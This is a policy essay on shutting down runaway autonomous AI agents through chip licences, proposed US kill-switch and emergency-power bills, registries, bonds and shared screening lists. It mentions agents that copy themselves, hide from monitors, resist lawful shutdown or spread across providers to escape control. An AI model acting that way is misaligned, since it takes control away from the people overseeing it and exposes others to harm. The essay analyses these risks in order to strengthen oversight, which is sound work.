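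Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, AI chips would need a valid licence to keep running, so whoever issued the licences could disable that agent's hardware even if the host did nothing. This would create a new chokepoint, at least for agents that need advanced chips. Axios reports that the technology would first need hardening against tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to agree to build it in. The scheme presumably wouldn't affect chips already in use, or an agent that runs on a small server and sends its requests to somebody else's model.

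### What the American bills would change

The U.S. Congress is considering several bills that would let the government stop an AI model. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to letting it cut off a particular agent. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use, or to shut down a whole model.

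The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. So the company couldn't delay a shutdown by appealing, which matters when an agent can copy itself within hours.

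The bill applies to companies that sell access to an AI system whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover stablecoin issuers, exchanges, or hosts that only rent out servers. The department would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release their models' weights, so it might extend the rules somewhat, but including token issuers would stretch a law about AI systems very far.

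The definition of an incident also leaves out runaway agents that still pursue their intended goal. The bill describes loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, but an agent that keeps writing blog posts after its owner has died is still doing what the owner asked. The department could act if the agent hid from a monitor or interfered with a lawful shutdown, but perhaps not if it only kept posting.

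*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

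The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act intend its emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An agent that was only paying its bills would be unlikely to meet that test. It would fall even further short of the threshold in Anthropic's proposed bill, which is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

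These bills would mainly give the government more power over rented models. For an agent running a downloaded model, the government would still rely on the host, ordinary court orders and, from January 2027, the freeze powers in the GENIUS Act. The SAFE AI Act might help indirectly by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That would give developers a reason to track agents and to think harder before releasing weights.

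Emergency powers are also difficult to use without practice. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the recent California and federal proposals don't specify what evidence would justify a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure. A drill with a harmless agent, a willing host and a token issuer would answer some of these questions cheaply, without a new law.

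### Tying an agent to a responsible person

To cut off an agent at several chokepoints at once, someone has to link its wallet, server and model account to one another, and preferably to a person. One way to do this is through a registry. Marino and Juels mention ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that includes a public registry of agents' identities, so that agents can deal with strangers. An entry can show that two payments came from the same agent, but it doesn't have to name anyone responsible for the agent. Registration is voluntary, and most owners don't register their agents.

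A government could require agents to be registered and sellers to refuse those that aren't. But a seller can't easily tell an unregistered agent from a person using a script, so the rule would mostly affect owners already willing to comply. It could still save time in an emergency, because many runaway agents would presumably have started with law-abiding owners.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, similar to a company's. A court could then fine an agent, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond (money that someone else holds as security). Legal status would also give authorities an entity to name in sanctions when an agent has no owner. But Qu and colleagues warn that full legal personhood could let people blame the agent for harm they had caused. They would instead let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds, and still hold liable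 anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it.

A bond seems the more reliable part of this idea, since the money is already out of the agent's reach. Seizing funds later works only if the agent holds them in a form that someone can seize. But small lawful agents would struggle to afford a bond. The blog-writing agent in the earlier example cost about $195 a week to run and had $5 left over. It would need more than three years to save a bond equal to one month's costs, so its owner would have to pay.

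A simpler rule would require a reachable person for every server or model account prepaid with crypto. The seller would not have to work out whether the customer was an agent. If an account caused concern, the seller could use the one-day identity check suggested earlier for model accounts. Anyone who stood in as the customer for an agent would risk liability for what the agent did.

Such a check may weaken as models improve, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that they still could not reliably pass identity checks for cloud computing. The rule would also reduce lawful customers' privacy somewhat. It is still more likely to work than an agent registry, because it doesn't depend on agents identifying themselves.

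Qu and colleagues doubt that any such rule would eliminate self-sovereign agents. They argue that central control only affects how common these agents are, because an agent can spread across providers and countries and some developers will ignore the law. This seems too pessimistic about any particular group of copies. Under the growth condition, a group dies out if removals outpace new copies for long enough, although somebody could always release another agent.

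### Harm to lawful agents and their users

When several companies act on the same information, they also share its mistakes. Suppose a screening list wrongly includes a lawful agent. If a host, a model company, a token issuer and a payment processor all use that list, the agent loses its server, its model and its money on the same day. Its owner may be unable to switch suppliers during an appeal, because the new supplier may use the list too.

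If a host and an issuer each ran their own check, and each check wrongly flagged one lawful agent in a thousand, independently of the other, both would wrongly block only one lawful agent in a million. But independent checks take time. A reasonable compromise would let any one company briefly pause an agent on suspicion, but require a second source of evidence before other companies joined in or the pause became permanent. Two companies that bought their labels from the same analysis firm would not count as separate sources.

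Shutting down a whole model would affect by far the most people, since every customer would lose it along with the agent. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a related problem with controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic and later lifted. The department dealt directly with the company, and customers further down the chain received no notice, so a business that depended on the model had no chance to prepare a replacement.

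Lieu's bill has better protections. The company would have to notify users as far as practicable. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. But only the company could ask the department to reconsider an order, so a customer whose lawful agent stopped working could not appeal under the bill, and the company might not want to spend time making a request for a small account.

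Based on the growth condition, a less harmful first step would be for suppliers to let a suspected agent keep paying for its current server but refuse to sell it new ones. This would reduce *s* to zero. With copies lasting 20 days, their number would halve about every 14 days even without faster removal. A lawful agent could keep working while its owner answered questions. No single host could enforce this restriction, because it can't see what the agent buys elsewhere, but a payment processor or facilitator that serves many hosts could enforce part of it. A stablecoin freeze is unsuitable because it also blocks rent payments for the current server.
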